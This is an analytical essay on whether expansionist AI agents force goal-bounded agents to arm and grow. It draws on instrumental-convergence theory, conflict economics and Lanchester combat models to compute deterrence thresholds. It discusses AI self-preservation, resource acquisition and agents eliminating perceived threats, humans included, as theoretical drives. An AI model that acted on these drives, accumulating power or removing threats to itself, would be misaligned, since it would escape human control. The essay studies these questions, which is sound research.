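# Whether expansionist AI agents force agents with bounded goals to grow

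## The claim and where it comes from

An AI agent is a software system that acts with some independence to bring about a goal. Much of the writing on the risks of advanced AI concerns agents whose goals have no upper limit, since such an agent always has a use for more energy, matter and computing power. An agent whose goal has a limit could in principle stop once it reached that limit, but it is less clear that it could stop safely if its neighbors kept growing. It might have to build up resources and defenses it has no other use for, or else lose what it has to the agents that never stop.

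A *satiable agent*, also called a bounded agent, is one for which resources beyond some amount add little or nothing to its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of an AI that can mostly satisfy its goals with the energy from a single nuclear power plant. That energy is the agent's *holding*, the resources it needs to meet its goal. An *expansionist agent* always gains from more resources and acts to acquire them. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence, which can turn any spare matter into more paperclips.

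Satiable agents may be rarer than the definition suggests. According to the same supplement, a person wants only so much oxygen but will usually take more wealth if it comes easily, and a limited want added to an unlimited one makes an unlimited set of wants. For example, if one part of an agent's goal stops gaining at 100 units of resources and another part always keeps gaining from more, the 101st unit is still worth having. So an agent is satiable only if every part of its goal has a limit, and an agent with many messy goals probably has at least one that doesn't.

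An agent whose goal is limited in every respect may still seek resources without limit, because many different goals give reasons to seek the same means. This is called *instrumental convergence*. Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will have drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that counts grains of sand and an agent that computes digits of pi have unrelated goals, but both need electricity and both fail if someone switches them off.

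Bostrom extends this to limited goals. He argues that a superintelligent agent that cared only about one planet could still harvest the rest of the cosmos and use the surplus to build ever stronger defenses around that planet. But the agent in his example has no serious rivals and gives up almost nothing to expand. He adds that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents competing with others of similar power, and that nobody fully understands the strategic considerations in that case. The claim about expansionist neighbors therefore doesn't follow simply from instrumental convergence, because it concerns an agent that must give up a lot to grow and does so because staying small would be worse.

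### The claim in premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some agents expand.
2. Rivals can take a satiable agent's holding.
3. Protecting a holding costs resources.
4. The cost of protection rises as rivals grow.
5. So a satiable agent must grow as well, or suffer displacement.

Premise 1 is easy to accept in general but hard to apply to a particular neighbor. It matters most when a satiable agent can't tell whether a neighbor is expansionist or satiable, and so has to decide how heavily to arm against both kinds. Premises 2 and 3 depend on why an agent with a fixed goal would need to defend itself, which is less obvious than it seems if the agent would be content to finish its task and switch itself off.

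The argument depends most on premise 4, which turns on how many resources an agent needs to defend itself against a growing rival. If defense takes far fewer resources than attack, or if the agent's holding is worth too little to justify taking it, a rival can grow a thousandfold without greatly increasing what the agent needs for defense. Joe Carlsmith considers the unfavorable case in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*. His expansionists are "locust-like" agents that value growth and consumption in themselves. If warfare in space doesn't favor the defender, a small defense won't keep the locusts off, and the defender has to build an arsenal. It can't negotiate an end to the arms race either, because locusts, as Carlsmith imagines them, like building weapons. He says he is no expert on the physics. One commenter on the transcript thought defense would probably have the advantage in most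 respects, at odds of perhaps 80%. Both views are hunches, and premise 4 needs stronger evidence.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all four premises are true. It assumes that each satiable agent protects itself alone, and does so by growing for as long as its rivals do. Several agents might instead defend themselves as a coalition. Trade or tribute might make an attack pointless. An agent might grow for a while and stop once it was safe, in which case the pressure would be real but temporary. Finding out whether anything like this pressure has operated in practice requires historical evidence and experiments with AI agents.

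### The parable of the tribes

The argument predates the worry about AI. Schmookler (1984) proposed it in *The Parable of the Tribes* as a theory of how civilization developed. He asks the reader to imagine several tribes living within reach of each other. They all live in peace if every tribe chooses it, but he then supposes that one tribe is strong and bent on conquest.

Schmookler describes four things that can happen to an aggressor's neighbors. The aggressor may destroy a tribe and use its land, or defeat it but spare its people and remake their society to serve the aggressor's ends. A tribe may flee to a remote and undesirable place, in which case the empire takes the territory it left. Or a tribe may resist successfully, but if the enemy has better organization or weapons, the tribe has to acquire something similar and so comes to resemble the enemy. All four outcomes leave more of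 the region living by what Schmookler calls the ways of power. Peace needs everyone's consent, so, in his words, "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power."

Two features of the theory matter for satiable agents. First, it works by selection, so it doesn't require most tribes to desire power, or even to understand what is happening to them. Second, the process it describes has no natural stopping point, because people keep inventing new techniques and forms of organization that raise the power a society needs to survive. Schmookler remarks that the might of ancient Rome would not be enough today even in one of the weaker regions of the world. A tribe that armed itself adequately once would therefore have to do it again, which is a strong form of premise 4.

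The parable has gaps. The threatened tribes never combine against the aggressor, and none is too poor or too difficult a target to be worth conquering. The tribe that flees keeps its way of life on worse land, so even in Schmookler's telling, a group with modest wants can survive if it accepts a smaller holding. A tribe can also copy its enemy's weapons without adopting the enemy's ambitions, and for an agent with a fixed goal, keeping its own ambitions is most of what matters. Schmookler answers that organization, technology, ideology and psychology all contribute to a society's power, so selection for power can reshape a whole culture. This is plausible for human societies, whose values shift with their institutions, but less clearly true of an artificial agent that can arm itself while protecting its final goal from change.

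Schmookler cites as evidence the long trend toward larger and more centrally controlled societies. He concedes that the trend doesn't prove his case, because many of the same changes also helped societies reach goals unrelated to competition. He denies that the theory is rigidly deterministic, saying that particular events can depend on luck or leadership and that only the overall direction was inevitable.

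### Losing the holding and losing the share

"Displacement" in the conclusion can mean two things, which Bostrom distinguished in an earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). The paper describes a contest between "eudaemonic" agents, which keep consciousness and spend time on things like art, play and friendship, and rivals that put everything into competitive success. In the first sense, the rivals gradually obtain what the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents run out of resources and die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of the wealth keeps shrinking.

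An agent's share of the total can shrink while its holding stays the same. Suppose a satiable agent holds 100 units in a world of 1,000, or 10% of the total. The others then grow until the world contains 1,000,000 units, while the satiable agent keeps its 100. Its share has fallen to 0.01%, which is almost total displacement if we measure by share. But its holding hasn't changed, so it can still do whatever it could do before.

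Bostrom nevertheless calls the second outcome a disaster, because the rivals use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. He allows that strict enforcement of property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already own, but it would do nothing for the unclaimed resources that faster rivals reach first. That loss matters to anyone who wants as much eudaemonic life as possible, but not to an agent that would have left the other 999,900 units alone. Bostrom says the aim is to maximize the resources that eudaemonic agents possess, "or at any rate to prevent this quantity from falling to zero." A satiable agent's aim is close to the second, more modest one, except that it wants to keep its resources from falling below its holding.

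So a satiable agent may reasonably not mind a vanishing share, unless its goal is itself a share, such as a certain fraction of the votes in some assembly. More seriously, a small share may lead to the loss of the holding itself. In the example, everyone else together had 9 units for each unit the satiable agent had at the start, and 9,999 at the end. If the agent's safety depends on that ratio, losing share is dangerous even if it doesn't care about share as such, but the ratio may hardly matter if safety depends on whether attackers would gain more than they lost. Bostrom leans toward the pessimistic reading and questions whether the eudaemonic agents could hold off expropriation in the long run, although he adds that permanent alliances might save some of them. His preferred remedy is a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could change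 the rules of the competition so that they no longer put eudaemonic agents at a disadvantage.

### When competition decides

Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He thinks it is hard to see how anyone could prevent such a future without a world government (a form of singleton), strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage.

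The three conditions work differently. A world government can ban a practice that would give its adopters an edge. Under strong coordination, independent parties agree to restrict such a practice themselves, as states did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Defensive advantage makes both unnecessary, because an actor that is safe from attack can ignore what its competitors are doing. Assadi uses the term broadly, counting the sea that once kept farmers away from the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands as, in effect, a defensive advantage.

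From this, Assadi derives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future by multiplying three probabilities: that there will be no world government, that there will be no strong coordination given no world government, and that there will be no strong defensive advantage given the absence of both. The actual probability may be higher, since a world government could exist and still fail to stop the competition. For example, if each of the three probabilities is 70%, the bound is about 34%. He also multiplies by the probability that neither extinction nor a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI comes first. If that probability is 90%, the bound falls to about 31%.

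The arithmetic depends on the assumption that a world lacking all three conditions cannot avoid an evolutionary future. Assadi presents this as a view one may or may not take. He concludes that only someone very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold can dismiss the possibility of such a future. That's correct on his assumption, but a person can have that confidence without being especially sure of any one condition. Someone who assigned each condition a 78% chance, supposing the earlier ones had failed, would get a bound of about 1%.

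The bound also measures something broader than whether a satiable agent can keep what it wants. An evolutionary future concerns the direction of the world as a whole, and the world could develop in a way almost no one would have chosen while the agent still kept its 100 units. Of Assadi's conditions, only defensive advantage bears directly on whether the agent can keep them without anyone's help or permission.

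Nobody in this line of argument gives a firm timetable, and "must grow" means little without one. Schmookler allows that weaker ways of life can coexist with stronger ones for centuries. Assadi observes that many practices that seem to be a competitive disadvantage are widespread today, such as the tight restrictions many countries place on nuclear power. He suspects this is partly because rapid technological change alters what counts as an advantage before selection has time to act on it. He also suspects the pressure could return if technology ever stopped advancing. Bostrom expects selection to act faster among digital minds. Because a population of software agents that copy themselves could double in days or less, he warns that the less competitive might lose out quite soon.

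## How a fixed goal creates a need for defense

Suppose an agent's goal is to compute a billion digits of pi, save them on a disk and switch itself off. It needs protection from other agents only until it finishes. If the disk also has to survive for a million years, the agent has something to protect long after the calculation is over. The goal still requires only a billion digits, but the agent now has a reason for *defensive accumulation*, which means acquiring resources or capability only to protect a holding.

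The agent could lose the disk to an accident or to another agent, and the two dangers create different needs. An accident such as an earthquake doesn't become more likely when a neighbor grows, and it can't be deterred.

### Defense without a rival

Bostrom's most modest example is an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement makes the same point about an AI that wants one particular car to be red. It can spend energy making extra sure of the color and build defenses so that nobody can ever paint the car blue. Yudkowsky and Soares think that having one thing to guard until the end of time gives an AI a use for all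 the matter in the universe, even if nothing threatens it now, because aliens might arrive millions of years later.

Bostrom's paperclip example assumes that the agent gives up nothing that matters to it by acquiring extra resources. How much defense an agent builds depends on what it must give up. Suppose that success is worth 1,000 units to an agent, that it has a 1% chance of losing everything to an accident, and that each block of defenses halves the remaining chance. The first block is worth 5 units, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. If the agent must give up 1 unit of value for each block, it builds three and stops. If the amount it gives up also halves with each block, it never stops. Bostrom expects something like the second case for an agent alone in the universe, since a single launch of a self-copying probe could gather resources from a vast region.

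A satiable agent has no other use for surplus resources, so for it the main drawback of acquiring more is any risk to what it already holds. Launching a probe into empty space adds little risk, but launching one into space that a rival claims could start a war. This is why Bostrom's proviso about competitors of similar power matters. He gives the example of a late-starting agent that finds all the accessible resources already taken. Rivals give a satiable agent a new reason to arm, but they also weaken the old one, because the resources it could have taken at little risk are gone.

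A deadline would also stop the accumulation. An agent that needs its 32 paperclips to exist until Friday gains nothing from a defense that will be ready on Saturday, however few resources it takes. Merely caring less about the future would not be enough. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future resources exponentially, while the speed of light limits its growth to a polynomial rate. He argues that the discounting would not eventually make it stop expanding, because the present value of the resources spent on launching a probe 100 million years from now shrinks by the same factor as the present value of whatever the probe would bring back.

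An agent might also accept some risk, for instance by counting its goal as met once the chance of success reaches 99.9%. In the invented example, four blocks of defenses would be enough. The agent would then have no reason to add a fifth block, but also no reason not to. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a related result about an agent that doesn't care what happens in some region of the universe. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and never uses any up. They show that the agent can carry out such a plan in that region, using resources it had no other plans for, without doing any worse by its own goal. This shows only that the agent does equally well either way, so even a slight disadvantage to acting would make it better to leave the region alone. Accepting some risk is therefore a reliable limit only if acquiring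 resources has some disadvantage for the agent, or if its designers have made it prefer to use few of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an AI will keep growing if it has even one goal it can never be certain of having achieved. That may make satiable agents even rarer, but it doesn't show that an agent would have to keep growing if every part of its goal had a deadline or an accepted level of risk.

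Even an agent that wants more safety may not want more of what others need. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish "goal robust power", the ability to reach a fixed goal when circumstances change, from "resource control power", control over resources that matter to humanity. A traveler who can pay for a taxi to the airport if the bus breaks down has more goal robust power than one who can't. Levinstein and Rushing think any capable agent with a distant goal will predictably seek goal robust power. They are much less sure that it will seek resource control power, because what makes a plan robust depends on the goal. Money helps with many goals, but not much with becoming a Catholic monk. They think an AI plausibly would take aggressive measures if, for example, it saw humans, or another AI that humans might build, as a genuine threat to its survival.

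### When an attack doesn't pay

Unlike an accident, a rival can decide that an attack isn't worth the trouble. Let P be the *prize*, the value of the agent's holding to a rival that takes it, which may differ from its value to the agent. The agent has spent D units of resources on defenses, and the rival has to spend k units, the *exchange ratio*, to overcome each unit of defense. A successful attacker also captures a share s of the defenses in usable form. Captured computers would count toward s, but exploded mines would not.

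The attack costs the rival kD and brings in P + sD. It doesn't pay if kD is at least as large as P + sD, or in other words if

D ≥ P / (k − s), provided that k is greater than s.

This is *deterrence by cost*, which means making an attack cost more than the prize is worth. (At exact equality the rival breaks even, and we can suppose it stays at home.)

Suppose P is 100 and s is 0.2. If k is 2, the agent needs about 56 units of defense, because a rival would have to use 112 units to get through them and would gain only about 111. If k is 0.5, the agent needs about 333 units. If k is 0.2, no amount of defense is enough, because the rival uses 0.2 units to overcome each extra unit and then gets 0.2 units back, so it comes out 100 ahead whatever the agent builds. If k were even lower, more defense would make the agent a more tempting target.

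The condition doesn't depend on the rival's size. If k is 2 and a satiable agent protects a holding of 100 units with 56 units of defense, a rival would end up slightly poorer after attacking, whether it had 1,000 units or 1,000,000. The agent therefore has to grow to 156 units, but it can then stop, however large its neighbors become. This assumes that k stays the same as the rival grows, which it may not.

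Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, derives a condition of the same form from an economic model of two states in which attacks can fail. Leaving counterattacks aside, an attacker that commits R units of resources against fortifications of F wins with probability θR / (θR + φF), where θ and φ measure how effective a unit of attack and a unit of fortification are. The first unit gives the attacker roughly a θ/(φF) chance of winning. If the territory is worth V, that chance is worth θV/(φF), which is less than the unit itself once F is larger than θV/φ. Each later unit adds even less, so the attacker commits nothing. Here φ/θ plays the part of k, and since the attacker captures no defenses, the threshold is P/k. Grossman also assumes that neither state runs short of resources to mobilize, so the threshold holds against an attacker of any size, even one with unlimited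 resources.

In Grossman's model, a rival with something to lose is also much easier to deter. Two states divide a territory, and a state that attacks and loses forfeits its own part. Suppose the territory is worth 100, φ/θ is 0.5 and counterattacks are useless. Stopping every possible attack would take fortifications of 200. But if each state already holds half the territory, fortifications of about 17 on each side are enough to keep the peace. A satiable agent could benefit from this if it were able to threaten something its rival valued. It probably couldn't threaten much against a rival a thousand times its size, so the higher figure is the safer guide for a small agent.

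Defenses also wear out or become obsolete. In Grossman's model, if fortification is about as effective as attack and the states discount the future by about 10% a year, a fortified peace is both credible and better than war only if the fortifications last more than roughly eight years. If attack methods improve quickly, defenses against AI agents might not last nearly that long. The agent would then need a continuing income to keep replacing its 56 units, but this is still different from having to match a rival's growth.

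### A rival that ignores its losses

Deterrence by cost requires a rival that counts its losses. Expansionist agents usually should, because resources wasted on a bad attack are resources they can't use elsewhere. But a rival might misjudge the cost, or want one particular holding more than everything else it owns. Carlsmith's locusts enjoy building weapons, and might not see spending on weapons as a cost at all. Against such a rival the agent needs *denial*, which means making an attack fail whatever the attacker is willing to spend. If the rival can send a force of A, the attack fails only if kD is at least A. So the agent needs

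D ≥ A / k,

and this does grow with the rival. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with P = 100 and s = 0.2.

| Exchange ratio (k) | Defense needed for deterrence by cost | For denial, if A = 100 | For denial, if A = 1,000 | For denial, if A = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 50 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.2 | No amount is enough | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

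Against a rival that counts its losses, the agent needs only the smaller of the two amounts. If k is 2 and the rival's force is 100, 50 units of defense are enough because the rival can't get through them. The agent's need grows with the rival's force until that force reaches about 111, then stays at 56. If k is 0.5, the need levels off at 333 once the rival's force reaches about 167. If k is 0.2, the need never levels off, and the agent must add five units of defense for each unit of force the rival adds.

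The premise that protection takes more resources as a rival grows is true when the rival is weak, ignores its losses, or can attack with very few resources. It is false when a strong rival weighs its losses and faces a reasonable exchange ratio. This exception matters because the rivals that worry people most are strong and calculating.

The rival's size could still affect how much defense the agent needs, by raising the prize. Bostrom thinks an agent with almost any goal would often have reason to eliminate potential threats, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI might see humans as a source of threats even if the humans clearly didn't want to compete with it. Suppose a rival with 1,000,000 units thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a satiable agent will one day make it lose everything. Removing the agent is then worth 1,000 units to the rival, plus the 100 it would gain from the holding.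 With a prize of 1,100 and k at 2, the agent needs about 611 units of defense instead of 56. The part of the prize that comes from removing a threat grows in proportion to the rival's size, because a larger rival has more to lose. A satiable agent needs much less defense if it looks harmless, but weapons tend to make an agent look dangerous.

### When peaceful producers survive

Economists have studied similar problems as a choice between producing things and taking them. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, observes that where people need to defend themselves against aggressors, even those who would rather be peaceful have to divide their efforts between production and conflict. The usual tool is a *contest success function*, a formula that turns each side's arms into a probability of winning. In the form that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, call the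 workhorse of the field, a side with arms G₁ facing a side with arms G₂ wins with probability

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ).

The number m is often called the decisiveness of conflict, because it determines how much an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. A defender whose attacker has ten times as many arms has a 24% chance of winning if m is 0.5, a 9% chance if m is 1, and a 1% chance if m is 2.

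In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asks when anarchy can last. By anarchy he means a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females (Hirshleifer 2009, a later printing). He finds that anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold: decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and each participant's income exceeds the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise anarchy may turn into a more organized system, such as a hierarchy, or dissolve into what he calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves too much to be worth defending.

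The second condition applies directly to satiable agents, because they have to hold the minimum their goal requires. An agent that owns 150 units and needs 100 of them for its goal can spare only 50 for defense. If defense requires 56, the agent has to acquire six more units that it doesn't otherwise want, or risk losing everything. An agent with very small needs might do better to copy the fish and keep nothing worth seizing in any one place.

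Low decisiveness, the first condition, helps weak parties survive, but it also makes it harder to stop attacks entirely, because even a small raid has a decent chance of success. Suppose the prize and the defenses are each worth 100 units. Under the contest formula with m at 1, an attacker's best choice is to spend nothing. With m at 0.5, its best choice is to spend about 9 units for a 23% chance of taking the prize. A producer who can rebuild after a raid might tolerate this, but an agent guarding one irreplaceable disk could not, so it would need much more than the conditions for stable anarchy.

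Some of these models allow complete security. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications and focus on a possible equilibrium in which nobody spends anything on weapons and every claim to property is fully secure. The distinction lets the model give one side an advantage when both spend the same amount. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say the defender typically has this advantage, but not always.

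A companion paper, *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995), models the contest over time between two dynasties, a potential predator and its prey, which pass on their wealth from one generation to the next. While the predator is relatively poor, the prey loses less wealth by tolerating some theft than by preventing it. Over the generations, the predator's relative wealth grows and the prey's property becomes less secure, until one generation of the prey decides to build enough fortifications to deter predation. This model looks closer to the claim about expansionist neighbors than the simple deterrence condition does, because the predator's growth eventually forces the prey to fortify.

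The generations that deter predation are more secure, but they accumulate productive capital more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated it. A satiable agent faces a different trade-off. It doesn't mind slow growth as long as it can maintain its defenses, but it can't tolerate thefts that cut into its holding. So it would probably choose to deter earlier than Grossman and Kim's prey does, and would give up less by doing so.

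It is hard to say how far to trust these results, because in 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions. That left no estimate of m to use for wars between states, let alone for conflicts between AI agents. The formula could also take a different form. Hirshleifer had pointed out that success might depend on the difference between the two sides' arms rather than their ratio. If a rival grew from 200 units to 2,000, a defender with 100 units would need 1,000 to keep the same odds under a ratio formula, and 1,900 under a difference formula.

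The result also depends on how united each side is. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, agrees that production breaks down in Hirshleifer's model when m is above one and each side acts as a single unit. But he finds that production can remain stable at high values of m if the sides are groups whose members would each prefer to leave the fighting to someone else. An AI agent that ran many copies of itself with the same goal might rarely have this problem, in which case Hirshleifer's more pessimistic result would fit it better.

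### How defense erodes a separate niche

A satiable agent might avoid conflict if it wants something no other agent wants. Levinstein and Rushing mention that control of one of Jupiter's moons could be crucial for some goals without giving its owner power over humanity's fate. An agent with such a goal would have *niche separation* from its neighbors, meaning they would use different resources and have nothing to compete for. If the moon is worth nothing to anyone else, the prize for seizing it is zero and the agent needs no deterrence.

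The value of taking the niche may not stay at zero, however. Bostrom expects mature technology to make basic matter and energy useful for almost any purpose, so even a dull moon would eventually become raw material. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an expansionist agent that doesn't care what happens on the moon still benefits from covering it with solar panels, if the panels yield more resources than they use. But their model includes no one who could resist, since each region changes only in response to the one agent's actions. If overcoming a region's defenses took more resources than the region yielded, the agent would no longer gain by taking it. So the result is a good reason to expect expansionists to take an undefended niche, but only a weak reason to expect them to take a defended one.

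Defending its niche makes an agent compete for the means of defense, even if no other agent competes with it over its goal. The owner of the moon needs computing power to watch for intruders, energy to run the computers, and skill at finding security flaws before an attacker does. Expansionist agents want all of these too. If they bid up the price of computing power, the owner has to give up more for the same protection, even if the amount it needs hasn't changed. But expansionists might also make computing power cheaper by building many more computers.

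The defenses are also worth stealing. Suppose the moon is worth only 5 units to a rival, k is 0.5, and s is 0.4 because the agent defends itself mainly with general-purpose computers. The agent then needs 50 units of defense to protect something worth 5. A successful attacker would gain 25 units, 20 of them from captured defenses.

Defenses that are useless to anyone else would largely solve this problem. If the computers erased and destroyed themselves when captured, so that s fell to zero, the agent would need 10 units instead of 50. It would still have to get those 10 from the same pool as everyone else.

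## What defense costs against a growing rival

In the earlier example, a satiable agent could stop at 56 units of defense only because the exchange ratio k stayed at 2 however large its rival became. If a larger attacker can overcome each unit of defense with fewer resources, k falls as the rival grows, and a defense that was enough last year may be too small this year.

### Measuring the offense-defense balance

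The *offense-defense balance* is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of forces, the balance is 3 to 1. Another measure is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources.

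Neither of these is the same as k, because an attacker doesn't necessarily lose all the forces it needs to win. Suppose an army must outnumber its enemy by three to one to win, and sends 3,000 soldiers against 1,000. It might lose 100 of them or 2,500, and the balance would be 3 to 1 in both cases. An attacker deciding whether the prize is worth it cares mostly about its losses, so a balance that seems to favor the defender may do little to deter an attack.

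Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out another problem. A fixed ratio of 3 to 1 implies that if $3 million is just enough to defeat $1 million, then $6 million is just enough to defeat $2 million. This may be false. A wall along half a border is nearly useless if the attacker can walk around it, so doubling its length can do far more than double the cost of an attack. They therefore treat the balance as something that changes with the amount the defender invests, D:

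R(D) = D / (the smallest attacking investment that achieves a given level of success).

A higher value means an easier attack. A proposed companion measure fixes the ratio between the two sides' investments and tracks how well the attacker does as both grow.

A single number for a whole domain is even less informative. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists several things people mean when they say that offense has the advantage in cyberspace: that states have more reason to attack, that defenders spend more than attackers, that attacks do a lot of damage, or merely that everyone has to remember thirty passwords. Some of these can be true while others are false. Published estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations also differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn concludes that defining one balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable.

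How much harm an offensive advantage does also depends on what an agent is protecting. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small amount of arms is then enough to deter attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and any wars are large. A large offensive advantage is less bad because wars, though more likely, are quicker and smaller. But a satiable agent guarding something irreplaceable gains little from this, since a quick defeat is as bad for it as a slow one.

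### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of combat in 1916, and they differ on whether a larger attacker loses fewer units in conquering the same defender. To compare them, suppose an attacker with A units fights a defender with D equally effective units until the defender has none left. The attacker captures no usable defenses.

The *linear law* describes a series of duels. Only a limited number of units can fight at once, as in a narrow pass, and the rest wait. Each side therefore loses units at the same rate, so the attacker loses D units destroying D defenders, whether it brought 1,000 units or 100,000. This is the case k = 1, where protecting a prize of P = 100 takes a defense of 100.

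The *square law* describes a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side's losses are then proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

dA/dt = −cD and dD/dt = −cA,

where c is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dD = D/A, or A dA = D dD. Integrating both sides shows that A² − D² stays constant throughout the battle. When the last defender is gone, the number of attackers left must therefore be √(A² − D²), and the attacker has lost

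A − √(A² − D²).

An attacker with 200 units loses about 27 of them against a defense of 100 units. An attacker with 1,000 loses only 5, and one with 10,000 loses half a unit. A larger force loses fewer units because it destroys the defenders before they can do much harm, and because each attacker faces only a small part of the defenders' fire.

The attack doesn't pay if the loss is at least P. For an attacker with more than P units, this means

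A − P ≥ √(A² − D²).

Squaring both sides gives A² − 2AP + P² ≥ A² − D², and so

D ≥ √(2AP − P²).

If the prize stays at 100, the defense needed grows roughly with the square root of the attacker's force. The table also shows the defense needed under the linear law and for denial, which requires the defender to match the attacker unit for unit under either law.

| Attacker's force (A) | Deterrence by cost, linear law | Deterrence by cost, square law | Denial |
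|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 436 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,411 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 4,471 | 100,000 |

The square-law figures depend heavily on the attacker capturing nothing. If the attacker instead captured a fifth of the defenses as usable resources, the defender would need about 38,900 units against a force of 100,000, rather than 4,471. Against very large forces, it would need about 38% of the attacker's force, so its defenses would have to grow almost as fast as its rival. Under the square law, a satiable agent has even more reason to use defenses that are worthless to anyone else.

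Better weapons are a poor substitute for numbers under this law. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) defines a side's fighting strength as the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If the attacker's force grew from 1,000 to 100,000 units, a defender that stayed at 436 units would need each one to be about 105 times as effective as an attacking unit.

### How fast the need grows

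Suppose the rival starts with a force of 1,000 and doubles it every year. Under the linear law, the satiable agent needs 100 units of defense at the start and still needs 100 ten years later. Under the square law, it needs 436 at the start and about 14,300 after ten years, so its defense must grow roughly 41% a year, doubling every two years. Denial would require its defense to double every year, from 1,000 to just over 1,000,000.

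The premise that a satiable agent needs more defenses as its rival grows is false under the linear law and true under the square law, even when the rival carefully weighs its losses. But under the square law, the defenses grow more slowly than the rival does, falling from 44% of the rival's force to about 1.4% over the ten years. The satiable agent could keep its whole holding while its share of all resources shrank toward zero.

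Growing by 41% a year may still be too much for the bounded agent. By the end, an agent that wanted only 100 units for its goal would own more than 14,000 units of defense, and it would have had to compete with an expansionist for them. If unclaimed resources ran out in year six, the agent could add to its defenses only by taking from others or by using what it had more efficiently. The rival's growth might also slow then, but it could keep growing by absorbing weaker neighbors.

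A in these formulas is the force the rival can send, which may be much smaller than everything it owns. Under the square law, sending a larger force reduces the attacker's losses in the battle, so an attacker that counts only those losses would send its whole force. But a rival with other enemies would leave its own territory open to them if it did this. A satiable agent is therefore safer next to an expansionist with several strong neighbors than next to an equally large one with none.

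### Which law fits

The square law applies when several members of the larger side can attack one opponent at once. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, illustrate this with 100 soldiers who fight 100 equally good opponents divided into two groups of 50. The united side has 87 soldiers left after destroying the first group and 71 after destroying the second. Under the linear law, the two sides would annihilate each other.

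The weaker side usually tries to stop the stronger side from ganging up on it. At Thermopylae in 480 BC, a few hundred Spartans held off tens of thousands of Persians for three days in a mountain pass where only the front ranks could fight. Johnson and MacKay think ganging up was common in raids between small groups during human evolution, but they call the evidence for the square law from battles "scant". An early study appeared to support the law, but later studies of land and air battles more often found results close to the linear law. One reason is that a disadvantaged force can usually find cover, choose its ground or spread out.

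MacKay reaches a similar view of the fit to the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. He expects poor fits because accurate data are hard to collect in a battle chaotic enough to match the square law's assumptions, while good data are likely to come from a series of small engagements. He also shows that when a small force has far better weapons, the early stages of a battle may roughly follow the linear law, even in the open, because the larger force can't use its numerical advantage.

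In a more general model that MacKay describes, the exponent on each side's numbers can take values other than one and two. With an exponent of 1.5, the defense needed against a force of 100,000 would be about 1,310 units, compared with 100 for an exponent of one and 4,471 for an exponent of two. One analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of 0.7, which would mean that a large army loses more soldiers than a small one in beating the same enemy. A sensible attacker would then send barely enough to win, and the defender would again need 100 units. But the best-fitting values differ enormously from battle to battle, and MacKay thinks this kind of model is of little use for predicting a particular battle.

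The evidence from human battles therefore leans toward the case that is better for satiable agents. It isn't clear how far this applies to AI agents. Soldiers get in each other's way and run out of room on the roads, whereas a million copies of an AI agent might coordinate well enough to gang up far more often. A defending AI agent might also be much better than a human army at hiding and dispersing.

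### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investments. In their model of a ground invasion, the defender can't predict where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly along a front, while the attacker concentrates its forces at a few points. But the attacker needs a certain local advantage to break through, and it can usefully fit only so many troops in one place.

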